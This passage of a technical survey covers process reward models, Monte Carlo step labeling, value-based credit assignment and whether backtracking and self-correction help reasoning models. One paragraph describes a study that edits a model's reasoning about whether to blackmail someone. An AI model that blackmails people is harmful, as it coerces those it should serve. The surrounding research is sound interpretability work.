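They then trained one PRM on these labels and another on labels that o1 had assigned to the same solutions under their rules for error propagation and error cessation. When each PRM chose among eight solutions from the Qwen model, the PRM trained on o1's labels picked a correct one for 78.6% of MATH problems, and the PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels did so for 75.2%. On solutions from the Llama model, the figures were 46.6% and 38.6%. The larger gap for Llama fits the idea that the Monte Carlo labels reflected the Qwen completer's own chances of success, though Llama's solutions also left more room for improvement. Because o1 was a far stronger model than the 7-billion-parameter completer,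 the comparison doesn't show which kind of label would work better if equally capable models produced both.

Completers also err predictably. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used four small Qwen and Llama models to label the solutions in ProcessBench, and compared the first step from which each completer failed with the first error that people had marked. Completers that rarely solved a problem from scratch tended to place the error too early, because they failed even from prefixes without errors. Stronger Qwen completers often placed it too late on problems they usually solved, because they could recover from the first mistake and began to fail only after more mistakes had accumulated.

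To make labels from different completers comparable, Ding and colleagues divide a step's soft label by the completer's success rate on the whole problem and cap the result at 1. If the two completers in the table solve the divisibility problem from scratch 90% and 50% of the time, their soft labels for step 3 change from 0.36 and 0.02 to 0.40 and 0.04. The labels remain far apart because these completers differ mainly in how often they notice a mistake, which their success rates from scratch don't measure.

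The correction is more useful for true steps on hard problems. If a completer solves a problem 20% of the time both from scratch and after a harmless opening step, the step's label rises from 0.2 to 1. Ding and colleagues apply these adjusted soft labels only to the steps just before the first complete failure, where completers most often misplace the error, and use hard labels elsewhere. With this and other training changes, their PRM's ProcessBench score rose from 19.9 to 59.1.

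To save computation, they run the completer only on solutions with wrong answers. If the completer usually solves a problem, they accept every step of the problem's right-answer solutions as correct. This is reasonable for short solutions, but in long traces it would label every recovered mistake as correct, including step 3, without running any continuations to check.

### Completers, judges and people compared

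Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, made the fullest comparison of labeling methods. They trained one PRM on Monte Carlo labels, one on labels from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model that judged each step, and one on the human labels in PRM800K. The first two training sets contain the same solutions. Best-of-8 is the average accuracy over seven sets of problems when the PRM chooses one of eight solutions to each problem.

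| Source of labels | Training samples | ProcessBench | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The three PRMs rank in opposite orders on the two tests. The PRM trained on human labels was best at detecting errors, with less than a third of the data, while the one trained on Monte Carlo labels was best at choosing solutions. The differences in choosing solutions are small, though, and picking the most common answer scored 66.2%, higher than all three PRMs.

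PRM800K and ProcessBench define correctness in nearly the same way, which explains part of the ProcessBench result. But the scores on individual datasets also point to a real weakness in Monte Carlo labels. The Monte Carlo PRM was the best of the three on grade-school problems. On the olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH, it correctly passed only 54.4% of the error-free solutions, against 95.4% for the PRM trained on a judge's labels and 86.3% for the one trained on human labels. A completer that often fails from sound prefixes would produce this tendency to reject error-free solutions to hard problems.

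Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to solutions with right answers but flawed reasoning. Choosing such a solution counts as a success in best-of-8, so a PRM that misses the flaw scores better than one that detects it. They tested several PRMs on ProcessBench solutions of this kind. Averaged over the four sources of problems, a Qwen model trained on Math-Shepherd's data located the error in 3.8% of them, and the same model trained on PRM800K did so in 38.2%. One would expect this gap if the completer, like the original model, could reach the right answer despite the flaw.

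The two kinds of PRM also need different ways of combining step scores. If each score is the probability that a step is free of error, the product or the minimum makes some sense. If each score is a value, the last one already reflects everything before it. For the divisibility trace, the minimum is 0.5 but the last value is 1, and a competing solution that ends in 25 has a last value of 0. Using the last score picks the right answer without penalizing the trace for a mistake it later corrects.

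Zhang and colleagues found that the last step's score worked best for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, while the product and the minimum of the step scores worked better for the others. But they point out that a PRM that ranks solutions by the last score is acting as an outcome reward model. Four of the open PRMs they examined gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions, which suggests that those models' scores depended mainly on the answer even when the user took the minimum.

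They labeled each solution with both Monte Carlo estimation and a judge, and kept it only if both placed the first error at the same step. This discarded about 60% of the 860,000 samples. A PRM trained on the rest did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. With a larger dataset filtered in this way, their final 7-billion-parameter PRM scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6% on best-of-8, where it finally beat choosing the most common answer.

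Hard and soft labels performed similarly on unfiltered data, but hard labels were clearly better after filtering. The researchers attribute this to soft labels giving many entirely correct steps a target below 1, which blurs the line between correct and incorrect steps. That is a drawback for finding errors, but a target below 1 is accurate if the aim is to estimate the chance of success.

As a side effect, the filter tends to remove long traces with recovered mistakes, where a step can be false even though the trace is still likely to succeed. In the divisibility trace, a judge would place the first error at step 3, while labels from a completer that often repairs mistakes would usually show no error. The two disagree, so the filter drops the trace.

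### Discounting successes that depend on a correction

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, keep such cases and try to fix the labels. After sampling the continuations, they use a language model to check whether each one that reached the right answer has a later step that explicitly corrects the step under review. If it does, they count that continuation as a failure for the step under review.

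Suppose three of eight continuations from step 3 reach 23, and all three correct the least common multiple from 60 to 30. The ordinary soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1, but the check reduces both to 0. Step 5 keeps its label of 1 because continuations from there don't need to correct it. On this trace, a perfect judge would give much the same labels as error propagation and error cessation. Step 4 may be an exception, because a continuation might correct the claim about 60 without mentioning the total of 25.

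Xie and colleagues compared the labels with human ones from PRM800K. These are the F1 scores for hard labels, before and after a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model checked the continuations:

| Completer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.698 | 0.731 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 0.671 | 0.729 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.521 | 0.685 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.551 | 0.687 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.549 | 0.680 |

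The check improved every completer's labels. Without the check, the smallest model in the table gave the best labels, so a larger completer doesn't necessarily produce Monte Carlo labels closer to human judgment. Even with the check, the labels from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct matched the human ones on only 68.2% of steps.

One reason may be that a hard label passes a step if even one continuation counts as a success, so a judge that misses a few corrections can pass a false step. If the completer succeeds 36% of the time from step 3 and the judge catches nine corrections out of ten, each continuation has a 3.6% chance of counting as a success. Over eight continuations, the false step passes 25% of the time. If the judge catches only half of the corrections, the step passes 80% of the time. The judge also looks for explicit corrections, so it could miss a continuation that lists 30, 60 and 90 without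 saying that the earlier claim was wrong.

The check can lower a label but never raise it, so it can't correct the label of a true step from which every continuation failed. To correct such labels, Xie and colleagues retrain the PRM in rounds. After each round, the PRM scores all the training steps, and wherever its score differs from the current label by more than a set amount, the score replaces the label. If a true step has a label of 0 and the PRM gives it 0.7, its new label is 0.7. The method relies on the PRM being right more often than the labels it replaces, so it comes after the check.

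| Training labels | ProcessBench | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Monte Carlo | 30.4 | 71.5% |
| After checking for corrections | 44.3 | 74.7% |
| After retraining in rounds | 57.4 | 75.9% |

Both stages greatly improved error detection. The final PRM was also much better at choosing solutions than the one trained on ordinary labels, but it only matched choosing the most common answer, which needs no PRM and was right 75.8% of the time.

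In one of the paper's examples, a solution factors 10,101 into 3, 7 and 481 and treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 times 37. The PRM trained on ordinary labels gave that step 88.9 out of 100, the PRM trained on checked labels gave it 42.6, and the final PRM gave it 35.8. The final PRM also gave low scores to the later steps, which rely on the false claim.

These results show that discounting corrections helps a PRM find original mistakes. They don't test whether the PRM scores the corrections properly, because the labels in ProcessBench and PRM800K stop at the first error.

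### Noisy labels, or accurate ones for a different question?

Xie and colleagues argue that whether a step is correct is "an intrinsic property of the reasoning trajectory" and shouldn't depend on which model finishes the solution. On this view, the difference between 97% and 15% for step 3 is an error in the labels. Zhang and colleagues make a similar distinction, using "PRM" only for a model that judges the current step and "value model" for one that predicts future success. Usage is not settled, however. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) acknowledges that some researchers define PRMs as value models, but it uses step correctness and considers only the position of the first error.

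Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, instead define the quality of a step as the probability of a right final answer given the problem and the steps so far. Under this definition, a success rate of 36% after a false step is not an error. The only noise comes from estimating the probability with a limited number of continuations, and they design their PRM to account for it.

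Their PRM predicts a probability distribution over the value instead of a single score. The mean μ serves as the usual score, and the concentration κ measures how tightly the distribution clusters around the mean. The standard deviation is √(μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1)). With a mean of 0.36, it is about 0.21 when κ is 4 and about 0.05 when κ is 99. Training rewards the PRM for giving high probability to the observed number of successes. If the predicted distribution is concentrated entirely at 0.36, the probability of 6 successes out of 16 is 20%, but the probability of 14 is only 0.003%. If the distribution is uniform, either count has a probability of about 6%, so a narrow distribution increases the reward when its mean is accurate and greatly reduces it when the mean is far off.

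Li and colleagues tested this on mathematical problems with images. Their PRM used both the mean and the uncertainty to choose among 16 solutions, and it beat a standard PRM trained on the same data by 1.3 to 3.4 points on average, depending on the underlying model. This method handles sampling noise, but the value is still specific to the completer, so it doesn't establish whether step 3 is true.

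The best case for value comes from reinforcement learning, where the training algorithm needs to know which steps changed the model's chance of success. A standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization or PPO, trains a second network to predict the value of each prefix. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025), in *VinePPO*, replaced that network with Monte Carlo estimates. At every step of a training solution, the current model writes nine continuations, and their average reward is the estimated value *V*(*t*). The estimated advantage of step *t* is then

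*V*(*t*) − *V*(*t* − 1),

and every token in the step receives it. The continuations serve only to estimate values, and the model doesn't train on them.

On the divisibility trace, training would make the false claim in step 3 less likely and the correction in step 5 more likely. If the model later became so good at correcting this mistake that step 3 no longer lowered its chance of reaching the right answer, the penalty on step 3 would disappear. The claim would still be false, but the outcome reward measures only whether the final answer is right, and avoiding the claim would no longer produce more right answers. The label should depend on the completer here because the completer is the model being trained.

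To check the estimates, Kazemnejad and colleagues computed more precise values from 256 continuations per prefix. On MATH solutions from DeepSeekMath 7B, their Monte Carlo estimates were off by 0.03 on average, compared with 0.11 for PPO's network. They also tested how well each method identified the highest-value step among five alternative next steps. PPO's network did little better than chance for most of training, while the Monte Carlo estimates identified the best step reliably.

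More accurate credit led to better models. These are accuracies on MATH after training, where GRPO is the algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* that gives every token in a solution the same credit:

| Model | GRPO | PPO | VinePPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B | 17.8% | 18.1% | 23.0% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 36.4% | 42.8% | 46.0% |

VinePPO used PPO's settings and changed only how it estimated advantages, so comparing the two isolates the effect of better value estimates quite well. Even one continuation per prefix raised the smaller model's accuracy to 19.9%, and three raised it to 21.2%. A single continuation gives a very noisy estimate, but one that is right on average, so the errors tend to cancel out over many training examples. Hard labels are not right on average, because a single lucky recovery turns a low value into a 1.

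This success doesn't justify every use of Monte Carlo labels. Math-Shepherd took its labels from a fixed 7-billion-parameter completer and used the resulting PRM to grade solutions from models with up to 70 billion parameters. The PRM's scores measured neither whether a step was true nor those models' own chances of success. The argument for labeling steps by value is strongest when the completions come from the current version of the model being trained, as in VinePPO.

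The main obstacle to doing the same with long traces is the amount of computation. Even on short solutions, VinePPO took up to five times as long per training iteration as PPO, though it reached PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time for the smaller model and two thirds for the larger. At nine continuations per step, an AIME trace of 469 steps, the average Belkhiter and colleagues counted, would need more than 4,200 continuations, many of them thousands of tokens long.

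*Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed by restarting from a single point. The model looks for the first wrong step in one of its failed solutions and writes several new continuations from just before it. Training then compares these continuations and updates the model only on the new text. The model's judgment of correctness determines where it restarts, and success rates determine what training reinforces. This method outperformed both GRPO and a version that restarted from random steps.

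Their results also roughly show how the two meanings of "correct" are related. The model reached the right answer nearly twice as often when it restarted from a prefix without errors as when the prefix still contained one, but it often succeeded even with the error.

### Detours that help and mistakes that don't matter

A high value after a wrong step might mean that the step was useful, or only that the model could easily recover from it. A low value is just as ambiguous. In these four invented cases, the model writes a wrong or soon-abandoned stretch of reasoning, and a completer estimates the value before and after it:

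| Wrong or abandoned stretch | Value before | Value after | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slip on an easy problem | 0.95 | 0.90 | Slight harm |
| A failed attempt that rules out a tempting method | 0.60 | 0.90 | Help |
| A false claim that the model seldom notices | 0.80 | 0.30 | Serious harm |
| A failed attempt on a hard problem that reveals a pattern | 0.10 | 0.30 | Help |

Suppose the model eventually reaches the right answer in all four cases. The second and fourth stretches are productive detours, since they raised its chances. The first and third are mistakes that lowered its chances, though it still succeeded. The value after a stretch isn't enough to tell the two kinds apart, because 0.90 and 0.30 each follow one detour and one mistake. Hard labels are even less informative. With eight continuations, a stretch that ends at 0.30 is labeled "correct" 94% of the time, so all four will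 usually get that label.

The change in value separates them, so some researchers reward progress instead of the value itself. But the change is harder to measure. If a prefix has a value near 0.5, an estimate from eight continuations has a standard error of about 0.18, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 0.25. An apparent gain of 0.2 could easily be due to chance.

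The change in value over a stretch also depends on whether the stretch includes the correction. Steps 3 to 5 of the divisibility trace together raise the value because the model finds that the least common multiple is 30. This makes the whole detour look productive, but the model would have reached about 0.95 without the mistake if it had written the right multiple at step 3. Crediting the mistake with the gain would require showing that the model was less likely to find that multiple without it.

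Self-correction doesn't have a uniform effect on value in real long traces either. Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, measured success rates from successive prefixes of reasoning models' traces on the 2025 AIME. The rates generally rose over successful traces and stayed low and erratic in unsuccessful ones. Self-correction brought some large rises but also some drops. A drop doesn't prove that the correction was false, because a model can be right that its current approach has a flaw and then switch to one it is even less able to finish.

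## How much wrong turns and reflection contribute to the answer

When a trace contains a wrong turn but still ends in the right answer, people may partly credit the wrong turn and call it productive, which can mean three different things.

A wrong step may have helped by ruling something out. In the problem about remainders on division by 23, the solver tried 3 and saw that it failed, which left one fewer candidate. A wrong step may also have produced something that the final answer uses. Step 4 of the divisibility trace gives a wrong total, but it also sets up the subtraction that step 7 repeats with the right number. Or the step may not have helped at all, and the model would have done as well or better without it. The claim about 60 in step 3 is probably this kind of mistake.

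### Taking the wrong turn out

To tell these apart, a researcher can estimate the model's success rate from a point just after the wrong turn, as for a Monte Carlo label, and again with the wrong turn deleted. For a third estimate, the researcher replaces the wrong turn with a short note on what failed.

| What the wrong turn did | After deletion | With a note that it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Ruled something out | Success falls | Success recovers |
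| Left content that the answer uses | Success falls | Success stays low unless the note keeps the content |
| Nothing useful | Success stays level or rises | Much the same as after deletion |

The result depends on how much the researcher deletes. In the divisibility trace, deleting steps 3 to 5 would lower the success rate from 0.95 to 0.8. Deleting steps 3 and 4 but keeping the statement that the least common multiple is 30 would probably leave the rate near 0.95.

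Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, ran this test on competition problems. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet draw each trace as a graph and mark the branches that the reasoning model had abandoned. They then edited 80 traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from gpt-oss-120b, and sampled eight continuations of each version with no limit on length. These are the success rates:

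| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch deleted | Summary instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first failed branch | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last failed branch | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, first failed branch | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, last failed branch | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Deleting the failed branch raised success by 8 to 14 points. Summarizing it never worked better than deleting it, which is evidence that the model didn't need to know what these branches had ruled out. Feng and colleagues conclude that a failed branch biases what the model writes next, even after the model has backtracked.

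However, every trace in the experiment had ended in a wrong answer, and this selection alone could produce much of the pattern. Suppose the success rate is 0.5 before a branch, and that half of all branches raise it to 0.8 while the other half lower it to 0.2. Branches then have no effect on average. But four fifths of the failures come from traces whose branch lowered the rate, so among failed traces the average rate after the branch is 0.32, and deleting the branch seems to add 18 percentage points. The experiment shows that abandoned branches did harm in these failures, but measuring their general effect would require making the same edits to traces that ended in correct answers.

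In another analysis, which included successful traces, Feng and colleagues sampled 16 traces per question from ten models and compared traces for the same question. The share of steps in abandoned branches predicted wrong answers more consistently than a trace's length or the amount of reviewing in it. The link was clearest on hard problems, while on easier ones some DeepSeek models did better with more review. Choosing the trace with the smallest abandoned share out of 64 raised accuracy on the 2025 AIME by roughly 5 to 13 points. Feng and colleagues treat this as causal evidence, which seems too strong. A model that finds a workable approach early will abandon few branches and tend to answer correctly, whether or not abandoned branches do any harm.

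*ARBOR* (2026), which tracks the state of the reasoning through long traces, finds that models return to an abandoned branch in between 20% and 70% of cases, depending on the task. Some of those branches presumably contribute to the answer.

### Content that comes back, and text the model wouldn't write

Deleting a sentence doesn't stop the model from writing it again. If 40% of the new continuations repeat the claim about 60, those continuations don't show how the model does without it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) measure how many times they have to resample before a sentence's content stops reappearing, and call this the sentence's resilience. They then compare the model's answers using only continuations in which nothing similar reappears. This filtering removes the repeats but can bias the comparison, because the continuations that avoid a mistake may be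 the ones that found an easier method.

Macar and colleagues also show that editing a trace by hand can give misleading results. In their main experiments, they insert sentences expressing doubt or second thoughts into a model's reasoning about whether to blackmail someone. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other traces changed the decision very little. Sentences with the same meaning that the model had produced at that point changed it much more, and in some cases stopped the blackmail altogether. The model often ignored or quickly overrode text that didn't fit. So a mistake that a researcher inserts in a trace may have a different effect from one the model makes.

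Resampling takes a lot of compute, and Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) avoid it in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by keeping the trace fixed. They remove one unit at a time and compute the probability the model assigns to each later unit. They then use linear regression to turn the changes in average log probability per token into scores for how much each unit influences each later one. The number of passes through the model grows only in proportion to the number of units.

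This comes closer to measuring what the answer uses, but a step can influence later wording without helping the model reach the answer. Without step 3 of the divisibility trace, the model would be less likely to write "Wait, 30 is divisible by both" in step 5, so step 3 would get a high score for influencing step 5. The mistake in step 3 did cause the correction, but the model may not have needed the mistake to reach 23.

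### What happens after the first answer

Many traces continue after reaching an answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. A language model marked every line that gave a candidate answer, and people judged 94% of 426 sampled marks correct. Each stretch of text between one candidate and the next counted as a reflection.

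More than 90% of reflections left the answer as it was, whether right or wrong. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first candidate answer made up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

Part of the reason is that there was often little left to fix. Kang and colleagues trained a small detector to stop Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer. Accuracy fell from 97.4% to 94.4% on 500 MATH problems and from 70.8% to 65.0% on the 2025 AIME. This means that the text after the first candidate answer had removed more than half of the errors on MATH and about a sixth on the AIME, though some of the drop in accuracy may come from the detector stopping in the wrong place.

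The result also depends on what counts as a first answer. In the divisibility trace the first candidate is 25, so steps 5 to 7 are a corrective reflection. If the model had written "Wait" right after step 3, before giving any total, its first candidate would have been 23, and the same correction wouldn't have counted as reflection. The method counts only rechecking after the first candidate, so we can conclude little from the result about backtracking before it. On harder problems the first candidate tends to come later in the trace, which leaves more room for this uncounted backtracking.

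*FoE* ("Forest of Errors"; Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the first solution in a trace is usually the best and that later ones can do harm. Its figures for Qwen3-8B on the 2025 AIME exclude cases where the first and later solutions were both right. In 15.5% of the remaining cases, the first solution was right and the later ones were wrong. In 5.4%, the first was wrong and the later ones were right, and in 79.1% all were wrong.

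The 79.1% is the share of cases where a wrong first solution stayed wrong, after excluding cases where the first solution and final answer were both right. Jiang and colleagues take it as the chance that a wrong first solution stays wrong, but that chance is 94% (79.1 out of 84.5). The 15.5% is the share of the same cases where a right first solution went wrong, not the chance of that happening, because the total excludes right first solutions that stayed right.

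Their figures compare the first solution with later ones, while those of Kang and colleagues compare the first candidate with the model's final answer. Both results can hold, even though Qwen3-8B lost accuracy on the same competition when it had to stop at its first candidate, because a model can write a bad second solution and still submit its first.

Jiang and colleagues also traced how errors lead to further errors. Qwen3-8B's first solutions to MATH problems averaged 3.9 separate chains of errors, and its later solutions averaged 5.6. When the researchers inserted a prompt pointing out an early error, the model properly corrected it 67% of the time during its first solution but less than 5% of the time during later ones. Usually it changed the wording and continued with the same faulty reasoning. In later solutions, the error was also further back in the text, which may have made it harder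 to fix.

*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) more directly measures the risk of losing a right answer by continuing to reason. In traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version of R1, it finds the first point, within 2,048 tokens, at which the model would answer correctly if it had to stop. The model then writes four new continuations from each of 379 such points. Accuracy falls by 3.6 percentage points on average, and in 348 cases all four continuations keep the right answer. This avoids the selection problem in the deletion experiment because the choice of points doesn't depend on how the original trace ended. However, it can only detect losses, because every continuation starts from a right answer.

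The same paper shows why a link between long traces and wrong answers is weak evidence against thinking longer. Accuracy among the traces still running falls as the token count rises, even though the answers in those traces improve. This can happen if the model finishes the easier problems first.

*ARBOR* reports that between a sixth and a third of failing traces contained a complete correct solution before the model tried something else. But most attempts made after a correct solution occur in traces that end correctly, so a rule against them would mainly save tokens.

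### A wrong start

An early error might do more damage than a late one. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) split traces at the word "Alternatively", so the first step is often a whole attempt at the problem. They sampled 64 traces for each of 60 AIME problems and made the model answer from the first step alone. For a 7-billion-parameter distilled version of R1, final accuracy was 40% lower when this early answer was wrong. The drop was 43% on problems the model usually failed and 33% on those it usually solved. However, an early answer can be wrong because the attempt is unfinished, so not all of these first steps contained a mistake.

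In another experiment, Liao and colleagues built the first step themselves from the model's correct final write-up, leaving out the sentences that stated the answer. They also made a second version in which the answer was off by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared. The model then had to continue from "Alternatively". The distilled model was right 94.8% of the time after the correct version and 28.5% after the altered one. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 71.4% and 37.0%.

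These gaps exaggerate the harm of a wrong start, because the correct version nearly gives the model the solution. The deletion test would instead compare the altered version with no inserted step. The altered text is also a nearly complete argument with one wrong number, unlike most early wrong turns. On the benchmark of faulty first steps that the researchers built later, the largest drop among eight models was 11.4%.

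### When searching within one trace should pay off

Wolf and colleagues offer a theory of why early errors matter and when wrong turns are worth making. They treat a long trace as a series of attempts. After each failed attempt, the model reflects and flags one step as invalid, which makes it less likely to take that step again.

The benefit of reflection depends on which step the model flags as wrong. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps with two options at each, which gives about a million possible solutions. Rejecting a wrong first step removes half of them, while rejecting one complete solution removes only that one. If reflection finds errors only in the second half of a solution until it has eliminated them all, the chance of taking the right first step doesn't improve during the first 2^10, or 1,024, attempts, and is no better than if the model had started afresh each time.

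If reflection finds the earliest error often enough, the number of attempts needed grows only polynomially with the length of the solution, whereas with independent attempts it can grow exponentially. For example, when each of 20 steps has a 70% chance of being right, about one in 1,250 independent attempts succeeds.

The gain appears even at a single step. Each flag on a step multiplies that step's relative likelihood by *e*^(−η), where η measures how strongly the model responds to flags. Suppose the right option starts at 1%, a single wrong option has the other 99%, and η is 1. After five flags on the wrong option, the right option's probability rises to about 60%.

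In this theory, a wrong turn helps only by ruling something out. Endorsing a step is riskier than criticizing one, because a reflection that endorses a wrong step makes a right answer less likely. This is in tension with real traces, where most reflections after a first answer confirm it. The theory also assumes that the right next step always has some minimum probability and that the model doesn't resume from a prefix it has already rejected. Wolf and colleagues find that real models do return to rejected prefixes, and that this accounts for many of their failures. They tested whether a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model could find the earliest error in simple arithmetic and equations with one planted mistake, so it is unclear how often models can do this in hard mathematics.

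Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, compared search within a single trace with several independent attempts, using equal computation. They trained small models from scratch on Sudoku and on CountDown, a game in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. One model learned from complete records of a search program, including its dead ends. Another learned only from the correct paths. At test time, it made several independent attempts and succeeded if any of them was correct.

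The model with backtracking did better than the one without it on Sudoku, where solutions run much deeper, but worse on CountDown. There, it had learned to imitate an inefficient search program that solved only 57% of the puzzles, and making the model larger didn't help. Training it to skip one written step of the search brought its performance about level with that of the model without backtracking.

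After reinforcement learning, however, the backtracking model solved nearly 70% of the CountDown puzzles, having found better strategies than the ones it had imitated. The other model got much better at succeeding on its first try, but its attempts became so similar that further tries added little. Answers in both games are trivial to check, which favours independent attempts, but most mathematics problems have no such check at test time.

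### Benefits that come from training

A wrong turn that doesn't help reach the answer in its own trace can still be useful for training. Kang and colleagues took correct traces in which the right answer appeared more than six times and made six versions, cut after the first through sixth candidate answers. They trained a Llama and a Qwen model on each version, using the same number of tokens each time, so the longer traces covered only about half as many problems. Models trained on traces cut after the sixth candidate scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on traces cut after the first. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and later corrections for only 0.3.

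The researchers suspect that the extra text teaches several ways of solving the same problem. Corrections don't seem to explain the benefit. When the researchers varied the share of training traces with a successful correction from none to all, neither the models' accuracy nor the rate at which they fixed wrong answers showed any trend.

The best evidence that mistakes can help comes from a more artificial setting. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained models from scratch on computer-generated word problems. At each step of a solution, they inserted a mistake with a set probability, followed immediately by a marker withdrawing it. Each mistake was an attempt to compute a quantity whose inputs weren't yet known. When that probability was 50%, accuracy on one set of the hardest problems rose from 78% to 94%, even though the models saw fewer problems for the same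 number of tokens.

Training on corrected mistakes gave models more than the ability to retry. A model trained with a 20% rate of such mistakes backtracked fewer than 0.3 times per problem when tested. Letting a model trained on clean solutions retry whenever a detector found an error raised its accuracy by only about two points.

In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned existing models on multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the training solutions contained planted errors, each followed by a note that it was a mistake and a correction. Accuracy barely changed on multiplication, and on Sudoku it rose by about ten points for two of the three models.

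The models had learned to recognize planted errors better than natural ones. On Sudoku, a Qwen model noticed 94% of planted errors but only 8% of those made by a version of the same model trained on clean solutions. On multiplication, it noticed 78% of natural errors and corrected 40%, and in a quarter of cases it repeated the original mistake. The planted multiplication errors had included nearly all of the natural ones, so where an error occurred apparently mattered as well as what it looked like.

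The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Ye and colleagues also found that light fine-tuning, which changes only a small part of the model, failed to teach correction, while full training on many examples worked. A small pilot in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) had a similar result to the fine-tuning study. Two Qwen3 models learned to predict verified corrections of their own errors but didn't reliably recover from errors more often. The pilot was unlikely to detect a modest gain, because it used at most 25 test questions per model and accuracy was already 86% to 92%.

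The right amount of backtracking in the training data also varies by task. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, fine-tuned models on solutions with a fixed number of wrong branches and then applied reinforcement learning with a reward for the final answer. These are the results for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Sudoku, on Countdown with four to six numbers, and on ARC-1D, in which the solver works out a rule for transforming a row of cells:

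| Wrong branches per training solution | ARC-1D | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.1% | 38.9% | 14.4% |
| 1 | 86.9% | 69.7% | 0.0% |
| 2 (5 for Sudoku) | 86.1% | 60.8% | 28.9% |
| 3 (10 for Sudoku) | 84.8% | 32.4% | 0.0% |

Cai and colleagues conclude that harder problems call for more backtracking. The ARC-1D and Countdown patterns held for all three models they trained, and every model did better on Sudoku with five wrong branches than with none. But the two zero scores on Sudoku show that training was unstable, and three games that differ in many ways can't establish a rule about difficulty.

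Reinforcement learning can also change which attempts a model backtracks in, with little change in the total amount of backtracking. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) finds that total backtracking and average trace length barely changed after training. But the model backtracked more in its correct attempts, whose average length grew from 3,594 to 5,399 tokens, and less in its incorrect ones. Its backtracking may have become more useful, or the model may have begun to solve harder problems, which take more backtracking.

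## Whether penalizing mistakes suppresses reflection

A reward that penalizes wrong steps could teach a model to reason more carefully. It could also teach the model to avoid anything it might get wrong, including attempts that it would have corrected or learned from. The argument that it will do this has four premises:

1. Step graders give low scores to recovered mistakes.
2. Training on those scores makes the model less likely to write such steps.
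3. As the model makes fewer mistakes and takes fewer risks, it also writes fewer corrections.
4. Accuracy then falls on hard problems, where the model needs to try things and go back.

Graders that look for false statements give low scores to mistakes that the model later corrects, and some have explicit instructions to do so. Xie and colleagues' prompt for checking for later corrections also counts a significant omission or a misleading direction as a flaw, so a judge could reject a sound approach that the model tried and dropped.

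But a low score doesn't always make a step less likely. The formula in *DeepSeekMath* adds the scores of later steps to a step's own score, so the false claim about 60 had a positive total once the model had corrected it and the later steps were approved.

A fall in the number of corrections can be harmless. A model that learns to find the least common multiple correctly the first time, for example, has nothing to correct. The fall is harmful if the model makes just as many mistakes but stops checking for them, or if it gives up on approaches it isn't sure of. Counting how often a model writes "Wait" doesn't distinguish these cases. How much accuracy would fall depends on how much the lost corrections were contributing, and the evidence on that varies widely between problems and models.

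Some reward designs are already based on the assumption that penalizing mistakes can suppress reflection. For example, *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) keeps step rewards small on problems that the model seldom solves, to leave room for trial and error.

### Kimi k1.5's two next steps

*Kimi k1.5* (2025), a paper on the reasoning model of the same name from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives a version of this argument to explain why the model was trained without a value function. The paper describes a model partway through a trace with two possible next steps, one that leads directly to the right answer and one that contains an error. An oracle value function, which always gives the exact value, would assign the first step a higher value. The usual method of assigning credit would then give the wrong step a negative advantage, and training would make that step less likely.

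The developers object that exploring the wrong step is "extremely valuable" for learning to write long chains of thought. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the model can learn trial and error from any trace in which it makes a mistake, recovers and reaches the correct answer.

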